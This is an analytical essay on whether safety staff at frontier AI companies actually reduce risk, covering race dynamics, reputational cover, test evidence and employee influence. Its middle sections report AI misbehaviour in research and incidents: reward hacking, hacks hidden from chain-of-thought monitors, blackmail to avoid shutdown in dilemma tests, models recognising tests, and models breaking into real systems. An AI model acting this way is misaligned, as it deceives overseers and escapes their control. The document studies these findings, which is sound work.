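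One of Trammell's readers objected that companies were showing no "meaningful restraint" in 2024. If a company is already going as fast as it can, a safeguard can't make it go faster. Trammell mostly agreed but expected companies to show more restraint as AI became more dangerous. There is now a little more, since Anthropic has delayed training its next frontier model. But in the simple model, safety work backfires when companies are running at less than half speed, and companies that release rival models two days apart are probably going faster than that.

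The effect also depends on the kind of safety work. Trammell suggests making systems safer if companies were going to deploy them anyway, without making much more dangerous ones look acceptable. Tests for dangerous abilities, unlike safeguards, can persuade a company that the risk is higher than it thought. If a biologist finds that a model gives expert help with weapons, the company has a reason to slow down, which an engineer removes by building a filter for those answers. Tests can also speed up a release if the results are reassuring.

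A binding limit on the speed of AI development would solve most of this problem, but companies don't face one. As Gan points out, the voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't address how fast they develop AI.

### Lending a company credibility

Safety staff can also affect what other people believe about a company. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps AI companies lobby politicians, sell to consumers and recruit idealistic researchers to work on capabilities. Some critics go further and say that most safety work at these companies serves as an excuse to build ever more powerful models while the hardest problems remain unsolved. A team that looks for dangerous abilities can also be advertising, since it implies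 that the product is very powerful.

Safety work can add to the danger in this way only if it improves a company's image more than its actual safety. Investors, officials and job applicants will then demand too little further caution. The harm from that must also outweigh the work's direct benefit.

There is some evidence that the image matters. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes joining Anthropic in October 2024, largely because Zarkesh believed its founders understood the risks of AI and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh's first job there was research on training models to use computers, which makes them more capable. Zarkesh is only one person, but is the kind of recruit Ellen had in mind. Some people who have left AI companies now want to reverse this effect. Fortune (2026) reported that they were asking former colleagues whether they still wanted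 to "lend their labor" to a technology that could cause a catastrophe.

Ellen also blames organisations outside the companies. According to Ellen, the 80,000 Hours job board described Anthropic as a safety and research company and listed ordinary engineering jobs at the company as "handpicked" for people who want to do good. 80,000 Hours removed one listing after Ellen complained but kept most of the others. It says it lists only jobs consistent with its published advice, which tells readers to take enormous care before joining a company that might do great harm.

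Ren and colleagues use BBQ, a test of social bias, as an example of how safety tests can serve as marketing. Part of BBQ only checks whether a model can read a passage and answer correctly. Scores on that part closely track ability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety.

None of this shows that one more safety researcher makes much difference to a company's image. A commenter told Ellen that if safety-minded people refused these jobs, "the safety-washing will still be done, just marginally less effectively". Outsiders can see that a company has a safety team but can't easily judge how good it is. If an excellent researcher turns down a job and a mediocre one takes it, the company's models may become less safe while its reputation stays the same. The argument for refusing is stronger for famous researchers, whose names a company can use, and for large groups who refuse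 together.

Credibility can also help to pass good laws. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, a California law on AI safety, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of AI safety. Calvin had pointed to a more recent case, in which Anthropic shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), and thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing. In both cases, Anthropic's reputation for safety probably made politicians more willing to listen to it.

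On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, critics challenged its reputation for safety in a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety, where several of the researchers behind *Safetywashing* work, organised the statement. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The Center counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

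The statement is about the company's conduct, and someone could agree with all of it and still think Anthropic's safety staff do good. A month earlier, Amodei had answered similar criticism from Calvin, who objected to Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up AI research and its dropped pause commitment, among other things. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei called the spending ordinary business, defended the change to the commitment as necessary for flexibility, and accepted responsibility for some other mistakes. Amodei's main defence was that Anthropic can do far more to improve the whole industry if it stays at the frontier.

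### The safest company's reason to speed up

Zarkesh, who left Anthropic about three months before writing the letter, thinks the trouble starts with this defence. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, then altruistic people have a strong reason to keep it ahead. Anything that might make it fall behind, including caution, then looks like a danger to the world. Zarkesh found it disturbing how much it took for Anthropic to risk its lead.

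Safety work strengthens this reasoning. A better safety team makes it more plausible that the company is the safest one, which makes moving fast easier to justify. An excellent safety researcher could therefore make a company more willing to race, even while working only on safety.

Zarkesh cites changes in Anthropic's strategy as evidence. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Eventually, according to Zarkesh, it came to favor progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. Zarkesh also cites safety policies that gave way to competition, including the dropped commitment to pause.

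This history fits Zarkesh's explanation but doesn't prove it. Anthropic might have made the same changes because investors wanted growth, or because its leaders learned that companies behind the frontier have little influence. Zarkesh admits to motivated reasoning while at Anthropic, and may now see the company more clearly from outside or judge it too harshly.

The opposing argument is Amodei's "race to the top", in which a company that builds AI responsibly shows that it can be done and so puts pressure on its competitors to do the same. Amodei says this is "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. That is plausible, because a weak company's safety rules are easy to dismiss on the grounds that it has nothing to lose. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which may be an example of this effect.

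Zarkesh agrees with much of this, and in the letter credits Anthropic with setting important precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation, and doing an enormous amount to raise awareness of the risks. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with recent voluntary sacrifices. The company let outside evaluators work inside it, delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model, and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety.

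Zarkesh nevertheless finds Anthropic's overall effect hard to justify. Zarkesh thinks the company sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI, and that it also helped Chinese companies, which trained their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's. Zarkesh is more concerned that Anthropic's distrust of its competitors and of China has made cooperation harder.

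Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much an additional competitor could add to the danger. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies racing and 75% with three, because each company has more rivals to beat. But Gan assumes that all the companies are equally careful. A defender of Anthropic might argue that the third company makes the other two safer, and we can't use the model to test that.

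*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers that differ in how much they care about safety. In the model, subsidising the more careful developer does not reliably make the world safer unless it is much more careful than its competitors. Zarkesh saw Anthropic's competitors come to share many of its concerns. If the difference between the companies has shrunk, the case for keeping any one of them ahead is weaker.

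A lead may also change how the companies behind respond. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a game in which unsafe development let them move faster. Players who were behind chose it more often. Anthropic could take this as a reason not to fall behind, since it might then become less careful itself. But if Anthropic leads, its rivals may cut corners to catch up. Players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices, which gives some support to the hope that careful behaviour can spread. The game was simplified, though, so the results may not apply to real companies.

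In Gan's model, if one of the three companies almost stops its capabilities research, the other two also slow down somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This contradicts the common claim that a careful company would achieve nothing by slowing down alone because less careful ones would take its place. A rule that held all three companies to the same slow pace would lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the belief that Anthropic must lead gets in the way of such a rule, that could be the belief's most harmful effect.

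OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and are among the figures AI companies guard most closely. Zarkesh sees this as an act of good faith that could help the companies agree on a common pace. Perplexity loss is a crude guide to how dangerous a model is, and OpenAI may have chosen it because the measure suits it. Anthropic would have reasonable objections to it, as it would to almost any other proposal, and Zarkesh doubts that even Anthropic could tell those objections apart from its wish to stay ahead.

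## Why test scores and quiet launches do not settle the question

Safety staff also see technical evidence: test scores, flags from monitoring systems, their company's written risk assessments, and a growing list of models that the company has released without disaster. Each kind of evidence can seem to show that the work is helping when there is another reason it looks good. For example, Ren and colleagues found that safety scores tend to rise with a model's general ability.

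### Google's accidental penalty

Engineers train models partly by setting them tasks and rewarding good results. Sometimes a model learns to earn the reward through a shortcut, such as altering a test so that its faulty code passes, which researchers call reward hacking. The model often mentions the shortcut in its written reasoning, where staff can catch it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend investing in monitoring this reasoning. They also warn that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, so developers should consider how their decisions affect it.

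Google has since described how a developer can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to that reasoning, so the model could lose reward for writing about a shortcut. By the end of the run, words associated with hacking appeared 61% less often in its reasoning. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the model's behavior had greatly improved.

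Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and that the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the true number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Mentioned hacks fell only from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46.

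Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The hacking words stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the other one. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This was one small run, and Google caught the problem because it had a second measure that the penalty had not affected. Staff don't always have one. GPT-6 Astra, for example, drew fewer flags than its predecessor but was also better at controlling its written reasoning. The drop may well reflect better behaviour, but some of it could come from misbehaviour that the monitors no longer detect, and staff can't tell how much from the flag count alone.

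This ambiguity will probably grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) covers two abilities that make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor: solving problems without writing anything down, and controlling what it writes. Models that are better at predicting text are also better at the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can improve the second. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to monitor are already weakening in its pre-release tests.

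Staff can also miss a change because nobody has built a test for it. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its written reasoning better than any other current model, but people did not know this at its release because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

### Training on the test

A model can improve on a test without behaving better in other situations. Anthropic's researchers found this with tests for what they call agentic misalignment, which put a model in a fictional dilemma where it can reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair, so it could use the affair as blackmail. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over the three tests.

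In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first had Claude generate thousands of similar dilemmas and trained on the answers in which the model behaved well. This only cut the rate to 15%. Training on answers in which the model also reasoned about its values cut it to about 3%, and using roughly three times as much of this data cut it to about 1%.

Training of this kind did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a broader range of situations and which the researchers had kept out of training. Without these audits, a team that reached 1% would have good reason to think the training had worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released, was trained on such dilemmas and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training examples.

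Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it removes little of the underlying problem but weakens a test that staff use to find problems. The team would have been better informed without the training.

A different remedy worked better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. These conversations look much less like the test, since the model has no decision of its own to make. Training on them produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and this model also did better on a version of the audits. So alignment training can carry over to new situations, but the researchers could not have distinguished the two remedies by a high score on the target test.

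The effect of safety training can also depend on earlier stages of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same alignment training at the end, but the models came out with different values because they had learned from different documents earlier. A researcher who works only on the final stage may therefore get a good result that disappears when a colleague changes an earlier stage, or may credit their own method with an effect of the colleague's work.

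Seven months after Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, the company's interpretability team did not regard the general problem as solved. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### A low risk with another cause

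Risk assessments combine many such tests into one judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what their developers intend. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misbehaviour the company does not know about is very unlikely. It then claims that safeguards would probably limit the damage if one of these claims were wrong.

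A finding of low risk does not necessarily show that alignment research is working. Writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training.

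If they are right, the same models with the same flaws would have been about as safe for now even if the safety research had been much worse. This reassurance also will not last as the models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The second doubt matters more to an employee, because a "low" result carries almost no information if the method would produce it whether the risk was low or high.

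The reviewers did only a light review, based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Staff may know of evidence that would have reassured the reviewers. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A method can fail because the model recognises the test. If a model behaves well only for that reason, staff learn little from its good scores about what it does at other times. In March, METR (2026) raised this as its main objection to an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage. The August report lists the same limitation, acknowledging that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

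METR has had similar doubts about another danger, that AI could speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. In May, METR judged that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Staff could therefore have judged the current risk correctly but been late to notice that it was growing.

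Seeing more of the company's data doesn't necessarily resolve such questions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and both METR's evaluators and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

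### Twelve launches without a catastrophe

An employee who distrusts the tests might look at results instead. Suppose a company has released twelve models and none has caused a catastrophe. If each launch carries the same risk *p* and the launches are independent, the chance of twelve quiet ones in a row is

(1 − *p*)¹²

To find the highest risk that this record leaves open at 95% confidence, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

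*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

So twelve launches without a catastrophe can't alone rule out a risk of about 22% per launch, though the actual risk may be far lower. To rule out a risk above 1%, the company would need 299 launches without a catastrophe, and to rule out one above 0.1%, it would need almost 3,000.

The record is even less informative about the effect of anyone's work. In an example with invented numbers, each launch would carry a 1% risk without the safety team.

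| Effect of the team | Risk per launch | Chance of twelve quiet launches |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk | 0.5% | 94% |
| Changes nothing | 1% | 89% |
| Doubles the risk | 2% | 78% |

A team that doubles the danger will still see twelve quiet launches nearly four times out of five. Someone who began by thinking the three cases equally likely should shift only to about 36%, 34% and 30% after twelve quiet launches, even if those launches took years.

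The formula fits real launches poorly, mostly in ways that make the record less reassuring. Each model is more capable than the last, so the early launches were probably the safest and are weak evidence about the next one. Harm can also come long after a launch. On the other hand, staff learn from each release, which could lower the risk over time.

The same arithmetic applies to a perfect test score. If a model never attempts blackmail in 1,000 trials, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, it might attempt blackmail 3,000 times if a million users put it in a similar position.

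Smaller incidents are more common than catastrophes, so they give staff more to count, but only if someone finds them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems on three occasions during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff had searched about 141,000 test transcripts but missed some from tests that also had internet access. They found these in August while gathering material for METR, which led them to a fourth break-in, from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

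For roughly seven months, an employee could have believed in good faith that the January test had gone smoothly. The final search was very large and its result is reassuring, but the first search's result had looked reassuring too. None of the four incidents would have appeared in a record of launches, because they all happened during testing.

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has had no incident as severe, which Benton (2026) considers "partly a matter of luck" in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Benton worked on safety there until August, and if a member of the team can't credit its work with the difference, outsiders should hesitate to do so.

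### Which research is promising

Since results take so long to arrive, safety staff often rely on expert judgement. A project might seem worthwhile because senior colleagues think it will matter. Their opinion is some evidence, but it is weaker when experts disagree.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gives a rough measure of this. It tests whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research by having them choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs labelled by experts. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

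Random guessing would match the labels 50% of the time, so people who judge research share a good deal of taste. They would still differ from the labels on about 21 of the 92 pairs. Even if one expert admires a researcher's project, another might have funded something else.

The models' scores are hard to tell from luck. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, and the best model scored at the edge of that range. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. So an employee can't yet settle the question by asking the company's own AI which project to choose.

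The labels also record only what experts expect of a proposal. No one has checked them against how the research affected the risk, so agreeing with the experts doesn't show that a judgment is right. Experts who read the same papers and work at the same few companies may well make the same mistakes, in which case even 100% agreement would prove little.

### What the measurements do establish

Safety staff can often show that their work has improved a model, and sometimes they can show which step improved it.

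The advice experiment in *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, gave the researchers unusually clear evidence of what their work achieved. They built their training conversations in several steps, and in the last one Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's statement of values more closely. The model trained on the final versions misbehaved in about 1% of trials, compared with 19% when the researchers left out only that last step. Nothing else important differed between the two versions, so the rewriting very probably caused the difference.

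Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether a fix would survive further training, since later stages could easily undo it. In a separate experiment, they trained models on documents about Anthropic's statement of values and then put them through reinforcement learning, and the benefit lasted. Most of these experiments used smaller or older models, and the researchers say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods will work as models grow. But Anthropic has applied the methods to every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements in those models too.

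Google's accident also counts in favour of technical evidence. Its researchers compared a run with the penalty to a run without it, looked at the model's solutions as well as its words, and found a fault that was not visible in a single score. Other developers can now avoid the same mistake. Measurements are most convincing when staff have a comparison like this and measure something that nobody trained the model to do well on.

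Finding a flaw helps less if nobody fixes it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Testers had already found both faults, and Anthropic's system cards had described them, but the models still had them when they went onto the internet. Anthropic changed its practices within about a month of the incidents. If the same faults now appear less often in tests that the new training did not target, the staff who made the changes can claim a real improvement.

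Safeguards staff have another kind of evidence, because they sometimes see the attempts they block. In the reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says that Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Blocking a request doesn't necessarily prevent an attack, since the user may have been harmless or incompetent, or may have gone on to ask another company's model. But if even one of these users was serious, the filter could have saved a great many lives, a benefit that no launch record would show.

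All of this evidence is about the model, but helping is defined as reducing total risk across the field. Some of the benefit may spread to other companies, which Kutasov and colleagues hope will apply their techniques. The work can also backfire. A researcher who cuts misbehaviour from 19% to 1% has also removed a reason to delay the model, and tests of the model can't measure whether managers then release it sooner.

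## When being consulted is not influence

Safety staff can't tell from test results what managers will do with those results, so they often judge their effect on a company by how its managers treat them. A researcher will probably feel influential if managers ask for advice before a launch, thank the team for awkward findings and circulate draft policies for comment. But a company can do all of this and still make the same decisions it would have made without the researcher.

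Voice means raising a concern with people who can act on it, rather than leaving the organization. It brings influence only if it changes a decision. Pseudo-voice is when managers ask employees for their opinions without intending to consider them. But employees can also have voice without influence when everyone is sincere.

### Managers who pretend to listen

Employees who get a chance to speak tend to feel more fairly treated, trust their managers more and work harder. Managers can get these benefits from pseudo-voice, where they let employees speak but ignore what they say, as long as the employees don't notice.

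To study what happens when employees do notice, researchers surveyed staff at a Dutch healthcare organisation. Of the 325 employees invited, 137 answered. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how much say they had in decisions that affected them, how far their manager disregarded their input, how often they spoke up, and how much conflict their team had.

Employees with more opportunity to speak up did so more often, but the link was weaker among those who thought their manager disregarded them. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict with colleagues. The researchers concluded that pseudo-voice makes people speak up less, which then leads to conflict. A single survey can't establish that order, since conflict in a team may also make people speak up less.

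The researchers also surveyed 14 managers, who rated managers' disregard at 2.50 on average, while employees rated it at 2.08. So employees thought managers were listening slightly more than the managers did. The gap is small and the sample included only 14 managers, but it suggests that employees can miss the signs that managers are ignoring them. The researchers relied entirely on ratings and did not track whether any suggestion changed a decision.

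Many of the people who manage safety staff at frontier AI companies probably share their staff's worries about AI, so pseudo-voice is probably not the main problem there. But managers who sincerely want advice can still run a company in which advice changes very little.

### How sincere organisations absorb concerns

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American government agency that built dams and ran farm programmes. The agency brought outside groups into its work partly to protect itself from opposition, a practice Selznick called co-optation. Ordinary farmers joined local associations that helped carry out the agency's programmes but had little power over them. The agricultural colleges, which had strong political allies, gained so much power over the farm programme that they turned the agency against some of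 its own aims.

Bringing critics inside can therefore tame them or change the organisation. In the case Selznick studied, the groups that changed the agency were the ones whose support it needed. A safety researcher whom the company could easily replace is more like the farmers than the colleges in this respect.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave another explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations adopt the policies that outsiders expect so that they look legitimate, while the daily work goes on much as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school principal who introduces a plan for better teaching but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. This can happen without anyone lying, since the principal may believe in the plan and the teachers may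 be doing their best.

Lauren Edelman found something similar in how companies responded to American civil rights law. The law banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do, so many set up equal-opportunity offices and complaints procedures. Such an office is symbolic compliance if it signals respect for the law without changing whom the company hires or promotes. Edelman and colleagues later found that judges increasingly accepted these offices and procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

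The same could happen with AI law where it builds on the companies' own safety frameworks. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some rules now require companies to give their reasons for a release. This requirement may make managers think harder, or it may only give safety staff another document to write.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) argue that organisations now find it harder to adopt a policy without carrying it out, because outsiders demand more openness and treat the gap between policy and practice as a moral failure. More often, an organisation carries out its policy but never connects the practice to the goal it is meant to serve. According to Ali and colleagues' summary of the argument, this is more common when results are hard to measure, when insiders champion an outside cause, and when an organisation faces conflicting demands from outside.

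Safety work at an AI company fits all of these conditions. Nobody can count the catastrophes it prevents, many of the staff joined to serve a cause, and investors, lawmakers and critics want different things from the company. A team could follow policy exactly, running every test the safety framework requires and publishing every result, and still have no evidence that the tests lower total risk.

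Bromley and Powell also expect organisations to keep such practices separate from their main work. Ali and colleagues saw a hint of this when they contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of an AI ethics or responsible AI team at their company. Safety staff at a company like Anthropic are less isolated, because the risk report they draft goes to the chief executive.

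### What happens to a concern

Companies tend to grant requests that suit them and put off those that would cost a lot. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports on 115 survey responses from software engineers about ethical concerns they had at work, and on interviews with 21 of those engineers. Some were worried about a bug, others about a feature, a whole product or their employer's line of business. Bugs were the easiest to get fixed, because the company usually wanted a working product too.

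One engineer experienced both ends of this range. When the engineer questioned a safety simulation for construction cranes, the company investigated and found a mistake in the data. Crane accidents had been in the news, and everyone wanted the simulation to be right. On another project, a client wanted software to round off property coordinates, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. The engineer suggested having the software answer "maybe" for properties close to a boundary. The client refused to discuss it, and the engineer's manager threatened to fire the engineer.

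Deferral can be much friendlier than this. Another engineer objected to an app that tracked employees' phones and proposed turning off the tracking whenever they left the work site. The manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but said the change was too much work. An employee who judged their influence by whether the manager agreed would have mistaken this conversation for a success.

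Over time, staff learn which requests succeed. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people, most with some formal responsibility for ethics, at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees, and drew on their own fieldwork. They found that these staff often limited themselves to changes they thought the market would allow. A senior research leader said that colleagues won't follow a process they see as a roadblock that adds no value, because nobody makes them.

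This can happen without a conscious decision. Psychologists have found that people hold taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. These beliefs help explain who stays silent, even after allowing for personality, attitudes and working conditions. An employee who holds them may never think to make the request.

Dropping requests that managers seem likely to refuse makes a safety team's record look better than it is. Suppose a team wants ten things, drops the six it expects managers to refuse, and gets three of the other four. The team will remember a success rate of 75%, although it got only 30% of what it wanted.

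Managers may also credit staff with a decision that was coming anyway. A machine-learning researcher told Widder and colleagues about a project to identify people from photographs. Worried about bias and surveillance, the researcher persuaded managers to build a narrower tool that would only check whether two photographs showed the same person. The argument that worked was that the team was too small for the harder project. The researcher may well have influenced the decision, but an understaffed team might have switched to the easier project anyway, and a manager who thanked the researcher for raising ethical concerns would still have been sincere.

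Outside pressure also makes it hard for employees to tell whether they influenced a decision. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019, about their work on responsible AI. Interviewees most often described an employer that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press or the threat of regulation. A team that has argued for a change for a year may see the company adopt it a week after a critical article. The managers may have been able to act so quickly only because the team had a solution ready, or they might have found one without the team.

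Taking part in meetings and review boards can feel like an achievement. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Many found their colleagues friendly and keen to help. But without firm backing from senior leaders, they had to rely on personal persuasion. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they had built, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

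Product teams also often asked for an ethics review after they had trained a model and shortly before its launch, when any large change would have meant missing the deadline. One former employee said that nobody was hostile to suggestions, but people felt pressure to get the product out. The intern's task was to find proof that the harm from a product would cost the company more than preventing it. The intern never saw evidence that strong, and meanwhile the company carried on as before.

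A completed procedure can reassure people more than it should. Metcalf and colleagues warn that checklists and similar tools may give only an "illusion of completion". Drawing on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work, they compare technology companies with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA's engineers could raise concerns throughout, and they and their managers followed their risk procedures responsibly, but step by step they came to treat warning signs as normal. A safety board at an AI company could drift in the same way if it approves one model with a known weakness and then finds it hard to object to a slightly worse one.

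Promotion affects who is present when decisions are made. According to Ali and colleagues, companies judged employees on launches and on targets such as revenue, so anyone who delayed a product to look into a possible harm put their career at risk. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought managers heard their concerns because of the interviewees' seniority. One engineer in *It's about power* suggested changing a company by rising to the top, but expected that anyone who tried would have to compromise their ideals "quite heavily" on the way.

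If a company promotes people who already agree with its direction, its senior safety staff will find that its decisions usually match their advice. They may take this for influence when the company has chosen advisers it agrees with. Promotion can also reflect good judgement about which risks matter, so seniority doesn't show that someone has given in. But this kind of selection makes agreement between safety staff and the chief executive weaker evidence of influence than it seems.

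### How much a concession proves

Staff see a concession but not its cause. What they can ask is how much more likely the concession would be at a company where they have influence than at one where they don't. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance that safety staff can change the company's important decisions and a 50% chance that they can't. Let *a* be the probability of some event if they can, and *b* its probability if they can't. After seeing the event, the employee should believe that staff have influence with probability

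*a* / (*a* + *b*)

The probabilities in this table are invented.

| What the employee sees | Probability if staff have influence | Probability if they don't | Belief in influence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company grants a cheap request | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| The company refuses a cheap request | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| The company accepts a costly delay | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| The company refuses a costly delay | 70% | 95% | 42% |

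A minor concession, such as an extra paragraph in a system card, barely changes the employee's belief, because a company that ignores safety staff on important matters would usually grant it too. A costly delay is much stronger evidence that the company listens. Companies that listen rarely accept one, but they are six times as likely to do so as companies that don't.

The pattern reverses for refusals. An employee should lower their estimate to 33% when the company refuses an easy request, but only to 42% when it refuses a major delay, since a company that listens would also refuse such a delay most of the time. An employee who resigns in despair after losing one big argument may be reading too much into it, and so may one who is encouraged by a run of small successes.

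The measure of influence here is how much the company gives up. A team might spend six months persuading managers to publish a set of test results and remember it as a hard-won victory, even though the company gave up almost nothing by publishing them.

A costly delay can also have more than one cause. Suppose there is a separate 20% chance that engineers delay the launch because of a product fault, whatever safety staff do. The probability of a delay is then 44% if safety staff have influence and 24% if they don't, and seeing a delay raises the employee's belief that they have influence only to 65%. To get back to 86%, the employee would have to know that the product was otherwise ready.

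Ten small concessions are probably not much better evidence of influence than one, because they are likely to come from the same managers, with the same budget and habits. If the concessions were independent, each would multiply the odds by 0.9/0.8, and ten would raise the employee's belief from 50% to 76%. In the extreme case, though, the company has a standing rule to grant every request that takes less than a day's work. If 90% of companies where staff have influence have such a rule, and 80% of the others do, the first concession reveals the rule and raises the employee's belief to 53%. The next nine follow from the rule, so they don't raise it further.

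Real companies are somewhere between these two cases. An employee can get closer to independent evidence by looking at requests that were made to different managers, in different years, and that the company had different reasons to refuse. If a team asks only for what it knows it will get, the company grants every request whether or not the team has influence, so the employee's estimate stays at the 50% they started with.

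This depends on the employee's guesses about what a company would do if it weren't listening, which are hard to check. Someone who thinks an indifferent company would grant only 40% of easy requests should, after a single concession, go from 50% to 69% confidence that the company is listening. But 40% is implausibly low for the easiest requests, because even an indifferent company gains goodwill and keeps its researchers happy by granting them.

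### From ethics staff to safety staff

The field studies mainly cover concerns such as bias, privacy and surveillance, so their findings may not apply to people who work on catastrophic risks. Their samples were also small and self-selected. Widder and colleagues recruited people who had ethical concerns, and only one of their 21 interviewees worked at a large technology company at the time. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

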